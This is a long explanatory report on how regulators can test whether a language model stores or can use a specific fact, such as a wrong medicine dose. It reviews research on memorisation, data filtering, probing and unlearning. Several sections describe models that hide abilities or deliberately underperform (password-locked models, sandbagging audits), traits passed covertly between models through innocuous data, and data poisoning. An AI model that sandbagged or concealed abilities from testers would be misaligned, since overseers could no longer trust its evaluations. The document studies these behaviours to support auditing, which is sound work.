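Copyright protects the way an author expresses something. Advocate General Szpunar applied the same principle to news in the Google case, where he said that press publishers' rights cover the wording of an article but not the facts it reports, as Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* explains. Data protection law covers information about a person in any wording. A regulator worried that a model might give the wrong dose also cares about the information, so a test for exact wording can mislead it.

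A model might store the dose, perhaps from a patient's forum post, even if it can't reproduce a single sentence of the leaflet. Storing a fact takes far less capacity than storing the document that contains it. Specifying one of ten common doses takes about 3.3 bits, plus whatever the model needs to link the dose to the drug, while the leaflet's full text could take around 50,000 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and a calculation that a model with a trillion weights could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, if it trained on them 100 times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than a trillion weights, but few facts about an obscure medicine will appear 100 times in its training data.

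A model can also recite a sentence without using the information in it to answer questions. Given the leaflet's first page, a model might continue with "the usual daily dose is 50 mg" because it has memorised the sentence, yet tell a patient who asks in ordinary words to take 5 mg. An inspector should therefore follow the extraction test with a question that the leaflet doesn't answer directly, such as how many 5 mg tablets a patient should take each day. If the model answers "ten", it can use the wrong dose as well as recite it.

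## Controlled experiments on what a model learns from given data

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested when a model that can recite a text can also answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, so they knew exactly which facts the training data contained and how they were worded. Outsiders can't know this about a commercial model.

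### Facts that a model can recite but not use

After this training, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models to answer questions such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" about half of the people. They then asked the same questions about the other half. The models had already seen the question format during fine-tuning, so unfamiliarity with it couldn't explain a wrong answer.

In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order. The model learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because they always came first after the name. A larger model still failed after training on the biographies 1,350 times.

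Accuracy rose sharply when the same facts appeared in several forms:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about new people |
| --- | --- |
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. They fed the model a biography and checked at several points whether a probe could already identify the employer. With one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right nearly every time. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify the employer as soon as the person's name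 had appeared. A question supplies the name but not the rest of the biography, so only a link between the name and the employer helps the model answer it.

The number of copies of the withdrawn leaflet in the corpus can therefore mislead an inspector. A thousand identical copies might teach a model to recite the leaflet but not to answer a patient's question. A few forum posts, a news story and a translation might do more to enable the model to use the wrong dose in its answers. When a search returns many matches, the inspector should count different wordings separately from exact copies.

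Two other results from the same experiments suggest that a commercial model may be able to use a fact that appeared in only one training document. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some of the people several biographies each, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with only one. A model trained on varied descriptions of thousands of medicines may likewise learn to link a dose to a drug's name, even for a drug with a single leaflet. And when they mixed the questions and answers into the main training instead of saving them for later, accuracy with one biography per person rose to 86.6%. The developers of Olmo 3 and A.X K2 also put instruction data into the training of their base models, so the worst result probably doesn't apply to those models.

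### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that can answer questions about a fact may fail when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, but always in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

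When the training data stated a fact with the name first, the model gave the right description 50% of the time when prompted with the name, but never gave the right name when prompted with the description. The right name was no more probable than a random name from the data, so an inspector with the weights would have learned no more from measuring probabilities than from reading the model's answers.

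The models still couldn't reverse facts they had learned in training, even when the training data included paraphrases or other facts that appeared in both orders. They could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they had no general trouble with the logic.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. They suspect that its training data mostly mentions the celebrity first, but they couldn't check this without the corpus. GPT-4 might also have withheld names because its developer had trained it to protect people's privacy. However, Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

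Later research traced part of the problem to the way models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text. GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

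Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact. This made the models much better at answering reversed questions.

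These results come from models several generations old. A current model that writes out its reasoning before answering could get around the problem by listing candidates and checking each one in the direction it learned. It would still have to generate the right candidate, which is hardest for obscure people and medicines.

An inspector can guard against this problem with little effort by asking in both directions. A privacy regulator that asks "Who lives at this address?" might get no answer from a model that readily gives the address when asked about the person. For the leaflet, the inspector should name the medicine and ask for the dose, since the leaflet presents them in that order and patients ask in that order.

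### Facts that no document states

Suppose the corpus contains no copy of the leaflet and no sentence with the wrong dose, but does contain thousands of pharmacy records in which patients received 300 tablets of 5 mg for 30 days. Anyone who combined these numbers would conclude that the daily dose is 50 mg, but an inspector searching for "50 mg" would find nothing.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can make this kind of inference during training. They picked five cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction to a known place. They used only places at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't simply pick up the name of a nearby town. They also added small errors to the distances so that it couldn't match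 them to memorised figures.

No statement named the hidden city, but when Treutlein and colleagues asked what "City 50337" was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They did this without seeing any of the distances again or writing out any reasoning. They could also use the city's identity to choose a common local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right answer a probability of 57%.

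In another task, the models saw individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing these with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of documents contained the answer. The models weren't very accurate when asked for the exact figure. But those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than the others, which let the researchers identify the coin used to train 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

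The ability has limits. The models could often write down a simple rule such as "add 14" after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated rules. When each example came from one of two unnamed rules, they did better than chance but still poorly. The pharmacy example would be harder than the cities because the relevant records in a real corpus are scattered among billions of irrelevant documents, while Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned their models almost entirely on relevant data. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would make inferences of this kind in situations that matter for safety.

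That judgement is out of date, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4. Size alone may not explain the improvement, since OpenAI could have built or fine-tuned the two models differently. But it would be unwise to assume that a frontier model can't infer a dose just because GPT-3.5 had trouble with two mixed rules.

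On every task, GPT-3.5 was worse at making such inferences with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than it was after fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't tried to optimize the prompts and didn't let the model reason step by step, so better prompting might work. For now, if an inspector puts documents into a prompt and the model fails to draw a conclusion from them, that is weak evidence that training on them didn't teach it that conclusion.

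### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's preferences and other behavioural traits can pass to another model through text that has no visible connection with them. In their main experiments, a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student model on them, and the student then showed the trait too. Traits also passed through program code and written-out reasoning, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

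The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, which a regulator can check. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises the theorem behind this. If the two share their starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average.

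A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the teacher is the starting model with all its weights shifted slightly, and call the shift d. On any text, this changes the outputs by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student with the starting weights that trains to match those outputs takes a step in the direction JᵀJd. Multiplying the step by the teacher's shift shows whether the two point the same way:

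d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the student starts from a different model, d is no longer a small shift and the argument fails.

In practice the condition is less strict than the theorem suggests. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a later result in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs. In that paper's own experiments, if a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly as each student taught the next.

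Reading training text does little to reveal whether it will pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a version of GPT-4.1 nano that preferred a certain animal (the teacher) paraphrased sentences about other subjects. The paraphrases were faithful and a keyword search found nothing suspicious, yet training another copy of the model (the student) on them raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. Sentences that expressed the opposite preference raised it about as much. Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also miss the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student sometimes picks up a related trait instead. For example, if the teacher prefers one colour, the student might come to prefer another.

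These experiments concern general traits, such as preferences, and not particular facts. They don't show that a student model could learn something as specific as a wrong dose from a list of numbers. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to any difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, but it guarantees only a small move toward the teacher.

An inspector who asks which models wrote the training text should therefore also ask whether those models started from the same model as the one under inspection. If DeepSeek's expert models and its final model all began as copies of one base model, the inspector should test the experts as well as read the text they wrote.

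### Removing a whole subject

If a developer removes everything about a subject before training, the model may never learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out that material.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a list that another language model had compiled from specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two listed words, over 90% of the total, went straight into the corpus. A small classifier then screened the rest and rejected those that looked hazardous. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed words, about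 8% of the pre-training documents.

They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Many of its questions are easy to guess, and somebody who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. The team therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the model no options and measured how probable it found each answer. These are the results for the stricter filter, along with a test of general knowledge:

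| Test | No filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. The filtered model did no better than that on the second test, but it scored ten points above chance on the first, either because the answer options still contained hints or because some of the knowledge had got past the filter. The unfiltered model wasn't very good at these questions, so the filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to remove.

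O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, and the models showed substantial resistance to learning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner, and even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text could undo them. For a regulator, this is some of the best evidence that a model lacks knowledge, since a model that had only been trained not to reveal the knowledge should have recovered it quickly.

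The team doesn't claim that the protection is permanent. An attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run many thousands, and the team expects the attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data. Somebody might also find a better attack.

Filtering didn't help when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant summary was placed before each question. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage in the prompt. Filtering could fail in the same way if a search tool supplied the faulty leaflet.

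O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the specialist papers with false information, then added these versions to the last stage of training to try to make the filtered models confidently wrong. It didn't work, and the false papers often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the papers taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better, and that thousands of separately invented errors never produced a consistent false belief. A leaflet that repeats one definite error might be more effective, but the experiment shows that false text in the corpus doesn't guarantee a false answer.

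### Follow-ups on filtering

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on harmful questions by a third and left its useful abilities intact. Two-thirds of the margin remained, so a regulator can't tell how much a model still knows just from learning that its developer filtered the data.

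Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, have since studied how the effect changes with model size, using models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to keep biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical tokens, since a page about something else can contain a sentence of medicine. They mention that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents.

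The experiment measured the effect of filtering by how little training computation would leave an unfiltered model equally bad at predicting medical text. For the largest model, deleting documents was equivalent to cutting computation to about a thirtieth, and deleting tokens was equivalent to cutting it to less than a seven-thousandth. Both reductions were greater for larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

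Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, are less reassuring about how long the effect lasts. They also filtered out medicine, then counted the tokens of medical papers needed to bring a filtered model's penalty on such papers down to the unfiltered model's level. For a model with about a billion weights, 100,000 tokens were enough, which is roughly 0.0005% of what the model had trained on and slightly less than their smallest model had needed.

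This result differs from that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models resisted training on 305 million tokens, but the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning many of the facts in them, so the penalty should shrink sooner than the ability to answer questions returns. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed. A regulator told that a filter is "tamper-resistant" should ask which test the developer used.

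Glarou and Jaggi made filtered knowledge harder to restore by adding one step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The added step made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge in the largest model from 100,000 tokens to about 2.1 million, with little damage to its general performance. An inspector who found those documents on the developer's disks could easily conclude that the model had learned their contents, when the developer had used them in training to make the model forget.

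Filtering also works better on some targets than on others. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model resist being toxic. They suspect that rudeness, unlike virology, requires no precise facts and can emerge from almost any data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and warns that it can be costly and error-prone with very large corpora. Some developers of biology models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

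None of these experiments removed just one document. Deleting the leaflet would leave any other pages that repeat its error, and a filter broad enough to catch them all would probably also remove the pages with the correct dose.

### From small models to frontier models

Of the models in these filtering experiments with published sizes, the largest had 6.9 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 230 times as many and was trained on 60 times as many tokens. The biographies resemble real data even less, although *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts in much the same way as large language models.

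Some conclusions don't depend on model size. One model that recites a fact but can't use it refutes the idea that everything in the corpus is available to users, and one model that names Paris from a list of distances refutes the idea that a model knows only what its documents state. The percentages do depend on model size, so they can't support a claim in court that a model has a 9.7% chance of knowing a fact because it appeared in only one document.

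It's unclear whether filtering gets easier as models get larger. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that it does, but the trend stops at 1.8 billion weights. A filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents will let through more of them as the corpus grows, and in the poisoning experiments by Anthropic and its partners, about 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour at every model size tested. Planting a behaviour is different from teaching a body of knowledge, so the comparison is loose, but it's still a reason to test the finished model instead of relying on a trend from small ones.

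A regulator could commission its own experiment. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, or very roughly two days on a thousand modern AI chips. With twice that much computation, the regulator could have one model trained with a disputed source and one without it, and compare their answers. This would work for a large collection, such as all the health forums in a corpus, but a single leaflet would almost certainly make less difference than the ordinary variation between two training runs.

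## Testing for knowledge that a model does not show

A regulator that can't afford to train two versions of a model has to test the one it has. If the model gives the wrong dose, the inspector has to rule out a lucky guess or a hint in the question. If the model doesn't give the wrong dose, the inspector has to find out whether that dose is missing from the weights or is stored there but left out of the model's answers.

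### Standards for a positive demonstration

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, propose a standard that requires no access to the weights. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they wrote a question and its reverse, each in two wordings. For example, one question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They asked every question eight times, without search tools. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

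A model may make the same lucky guess all eight times, so Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess. An inspector can't choose the fact but can test it together with others. Suppose the leaflet also gives an unusual storage temperature and an unusual minimum age, and a model that never saw the leaflet would guess each of the three details correctly one time in ten. If the guesses are independent, it would get all three right about one time in a thousand.

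The prompt must not supply the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that translates French words. The prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. A leading question can also supply the answer. A model that tends to agree with users might say yes to "Is the dose 50 mg?" for any medicine, whether or not it knows the dose.

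In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and had them complete it. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. They acknowledge that a correction doesn't by itself show that the model had stored the fact, because the first few letters of a name rule out most other names. They therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong first tokens that began the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. Models continued from the correct tokens with more confidence, which is better evidence of stored knowledge. The method can't test for the wrong dose, because the first token, "50", is already the whole answer.

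Another problem is that the answers to published tests can end up in a training corpus, as Xu and colleagues found with MMLU. If a regulator posted its question about the leaflet online with the answer "50 mg", a later model could learn the dose from the test. It would contain the wrong dose, but its answer would no longer be evidence that it had trained on the leaflet. For tests of skill, an inspector can check for memorised answers by writing new questions of the same difficulty, keeping them off the web and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions.

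### Facts that models store but fail to give

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether a model had stored a fact, which they call encoding. They gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if the model succeeded more than half the time on either task. They switched off step-by-step reasoning for this test, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts.

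GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed the four-question standard on between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and on 11–12% with reasoning. Most of their wrong answers were therefore about facts they had encoded.

Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could give only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A withdrawn leaflet for an obscure medicine is probably rarer still, so a model's failure to give the dose is weak evidence that the dose isn't stored.

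The encoding figures could be too high if the models could guess some of the answers from the surrounding text. The text can't have revealed most of the answers, because the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, failed on 85% of the facts when given the same text. A much stronger model might still guess better from the same clues.

Calderon and colleagues found that models had trouble answering reverse questions but could usually pick the right answer from several options. They conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions. But when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, a model that sees "Oasis" among the options could instead use what it learned in the forward direction, that Oasis first played there. A multiple-choice question could help an inspector detect a fact that an open question misses, but it wouldn't show that the model can find the answer by itself.

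An inspector who follows an extraction test with patients' questions should ask each question both with and without reasoning, because reasoning can help the model give a dose that it would otherwise fail to give.

### Comparing outputs with internal activity

Gekhman and colleagues go further and look for knowledge that no ordinary prompt brings out. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers and pair every right one with every wrong one. They then use some method to score the answers:

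knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

Suppose the question is "What daily dose did the withdrawn leaflet give?" There are three right answers (in bold below) and four wrong ones, which makes twelve pairs. Here are two possible rankings, one from the model's outputs and one from a probe that reads its internal activity:

| Place | Ranked by outputs | Ranked by the probe |
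| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **50 mg** | **50 mg** |
| 2 | 5 mg | **50 milligrams** |
| 3 | **50 milligrams** | 5 mg |
| 4 | 10 mg | **0.05 g** |
| 5 | 25 mg | 10 mg |
| 6 | **0.05 g** | 25 mg |
| 7 | 100 mg | 100 mg |

In the first ranking, "50 mg" is above all four wrong answers, "50 milligrams" is above three and "0.05 g" is above one, so 8 of 12 pairs are in the correct order, or 0.67. The probe orders 11 of 12 pairs correctly, or 0.92. The relative gap is (11 − 8) ÷ 8, or 37.5%. The model's most likely answer is already correct here, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that users never see the correct answer.

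Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They had each model answer every question 1,000 times and used another language model to mark the answers. They scored the outputs in three ways: by the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was true. The probe beat all three for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap between the probe and the best output method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

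For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where no other wording of the true answer had appeared and the true answer had a probability below 1%.

One of the researchers' questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. When the researchers asked Gemma to check the answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be true. Only the probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

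The 9% is unlikely to be luck. If a model had produced 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct answer first about 1% of the time. But the correct answer was added from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, so a probe might rank it first just because it is a real, neatly formatted name. An inspector using this method should add some wrong answers from the database too, such as other real bus makers, and check that the probe ranks them low.

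Calderon and colleagues suggest a different reading of these results. Knowledge that only a probe seems able to find may appear in the model's output if the prompt resembles the passage where the model learned it. An inspector without access to the weights might then be able to find it through prompting. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because all thousand attempts used the same wording.

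The inspector also has to word the question about the wrong dose carefully. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so if the inspector asks for the medicine's proper dose, a good probe should score 5 mg higher than 50 mg, even if the model has also stored the leaflet's error. The inspector can avoid this by asking what the leaflet said, because 50 mg is then the correct answer.

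### What a probe may have learned

A probe can be more accurate than a model's own answers without revealing knowledge that the model fails to express. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models could identify when a user's request requires outside information, a calculation, or an action such as making a booking. Probes got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of the requests. When asked for the labels, the models got all three right for 54.4–69.5%.

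But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt for each of the four models contained four examples. The labels also followed the researchers' own rules, under which "find a hotel" counts only as a search even if the user plans to book. Classifiers given only the text of the requests got 83–86% right, so much of the gap may come from the probes' extra training. On requests with misleading words, the probes scored 58–62% and the text classifiers 36–39%, so the probes did find something beyond the wording. None of this concerns stored facts, so it supports Gekhman and colleagues' result only loosely.

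Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offer a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the internal activity of an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If "cat" got label 17, it kept that label in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which label belongs to which word. They then calculated

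selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 internal units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 internal units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the larger network can memorise nearly anything, so its high score is weak evidence about the language model, and even the linear probe memorised a lot.

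If an inspector trains a probe on the doses of 1,000 medicines and includes the heart medicine with the label "50 mg", the probe may learn the answer from the inspector. The most direct way to prevent this is to leave that medicine out of the probe's training data. Gekhman and colleagues kept their test questions out of their probe's training data and checked that the training questions revealed nothing about them.

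A probe can still learn a general pattern, such as that tablets for heart conditions come in certain doses. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for a similar problem. The researchers suspected that their probes could score well just from a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so they shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the original probes did better than their shuffled controls. An inspector could likewise shuffle the doses among heart medicines. A probe that had learned only what is typical of heart medicines would do about as well with the shuffled doses as with the real ones.

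*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probes need a baseline, but that the random labels used in control tasks make a poor one. In the real task, "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether the language model has learned the answer, so a selectivity of 26 has no clear meaning by itself.

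*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a model's activity carries the information, which is reasonable. But the model may never use that information when it answers. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more basic doubt about whether probes find beliefs at all. A probe trained on true and false sentences may detect something else that usually goes with truth, such as how often people write a sentence. One check is to add "not" to the test sentences. This makes the true ones false and the false ones true, so a probe that detects truth should reverse its ratings.

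*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, the internal signal of a true answer depends mostly on information flowing from the question. When the model lacks that knowledge, the signal comes from patterns in the answer it has just written. Probe results on rare facts therefore need caution. For example, a probe could correctly reject a hesitant or badly formed answer about the dose of an obscure medicine even though the model knows nothing about the dose.

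Gekhman and colleagues recognise the related problem that a model can contain information that an answer is wrong without containing the right one. Their method partly deals with this because the probe has to rank the right answer above all the plausible wrong ones for the same question. A model can contain knowledge without believing it, so if a probe that wasn't trained on the medicine reliably picks out 50 mg and passes the controls, the information is in the model in some form.

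### Eliciting an ability by fine-tuning

An inspector can train a model to perform as well as it can, instead of reading its internal activity. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well this works on models they had built with known abilities. These "password-locked" models perform well only when the prompt includes a password, and otherwise imitate a weaker model. The researchers tried to restore full performance by fine-tuning the models without the password.

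On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Restoring it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a long answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter. An inspector testing whether a model can give a dose will therefore probably need many examples, since a dose is also a short answer.

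When a model hid its ability in both coding and mathematics, fine-tuning it on demonstrations in one subject helped restore its ability in the other. Fine-tuning on a subject where the model had hidden nothing wasn't very effective. So for the leaflet, examples about the doses of other medicines would be better than examples about history.

Poor demonstrations limited how much ability the locked model recovered, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well short of its own full ability. This could be a serious problem when a model is better than the people testing it, because nobody can write good enough demonstrations.

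An inspector who can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning instead of training the model on examples. This restored most of the locked model's performance on code when its visible ability was high enough. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were rarely any correct solutions to reward.

Password-locked models follow a simple rule, but real models may fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons. Most of the locks also came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. The team therefore tested very small models that had the lock from the start of training. Restoring their performance took two to four times as much data, but still few examples.

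*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes games run by the UK AI Security Institute in which testers couldn't reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too.

### Facts that a developer has tried to remove

If a regulator orders a developer to remove the wrong dose, the developer will probably use "unlearning", which means changing a finished model so that it no longer has some piece of information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for success. If the answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In the notation of information theory,

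I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

Under this standard, nobody could tell from the weights whether the leaflet had given 50 mg or 40 mg. A model that merely refuses to discuss the medicine would not meet the standard.

No one can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They take a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model can then answer questions about the remaining facts, the unlearning had only hidden them. Most of the experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 628 facts and tested on 157.

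They tried three unlearning methods. One trains the model to make the unwanted facts less probable, another disrupts its internal activity on the unwanted subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

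The 88% recovery rate overstates how much of the information was still there, because it includes lucky guesses. Random answers to questions with four options are right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. That is 28 points above chance instead of 35, or about 80% of the original margin, which is still far too much for a developer to claim that the facts are gone.

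The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning: two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that information learned in fine-tuning is easier to remove. An unlearning method may therefore look more effective when a developer demonstrates it on invented facts, so a regulator should ask for a test on facts from pre-training.

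*K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes methods that change a model's weights from methods that leave them unchanged and intervene only while the model is running. Methods of the second kind, like an output filter, may block an answer without removing the information behind it.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can't prove information is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, bringing back some facts might not bring back the others. The test also needs a group of similar facts. If a developer claimed to have removed the errors in 200 leaflets from a model, an inspector could fine-tune the model on 160 of them and ask it about the other 40. With only one leaflet, there would be nothing to fine-tune on except the answer itself.

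### Separating revealing from teaching

Fine-tuning can bring out what a model already holds, but it can also teach the model something new. To tell which has happened, the inspector needs a control model, which is a similar model that never saw the facts, and has to fine-tune it in the same way. These invented scores show how the comparison works:

| Model under test, before and after | Control model, before and after | Likely explanation |
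| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% → 80% | 30% → 35% | The model already held most of the answers |
| 30% → 80% | 30% → 75% | The fine-tuning taught most of the answers |
| 30% → 35% | 30% → 35% | The fine-tuning brought out little or nothing |

Without the control, the first two cases would look the same.

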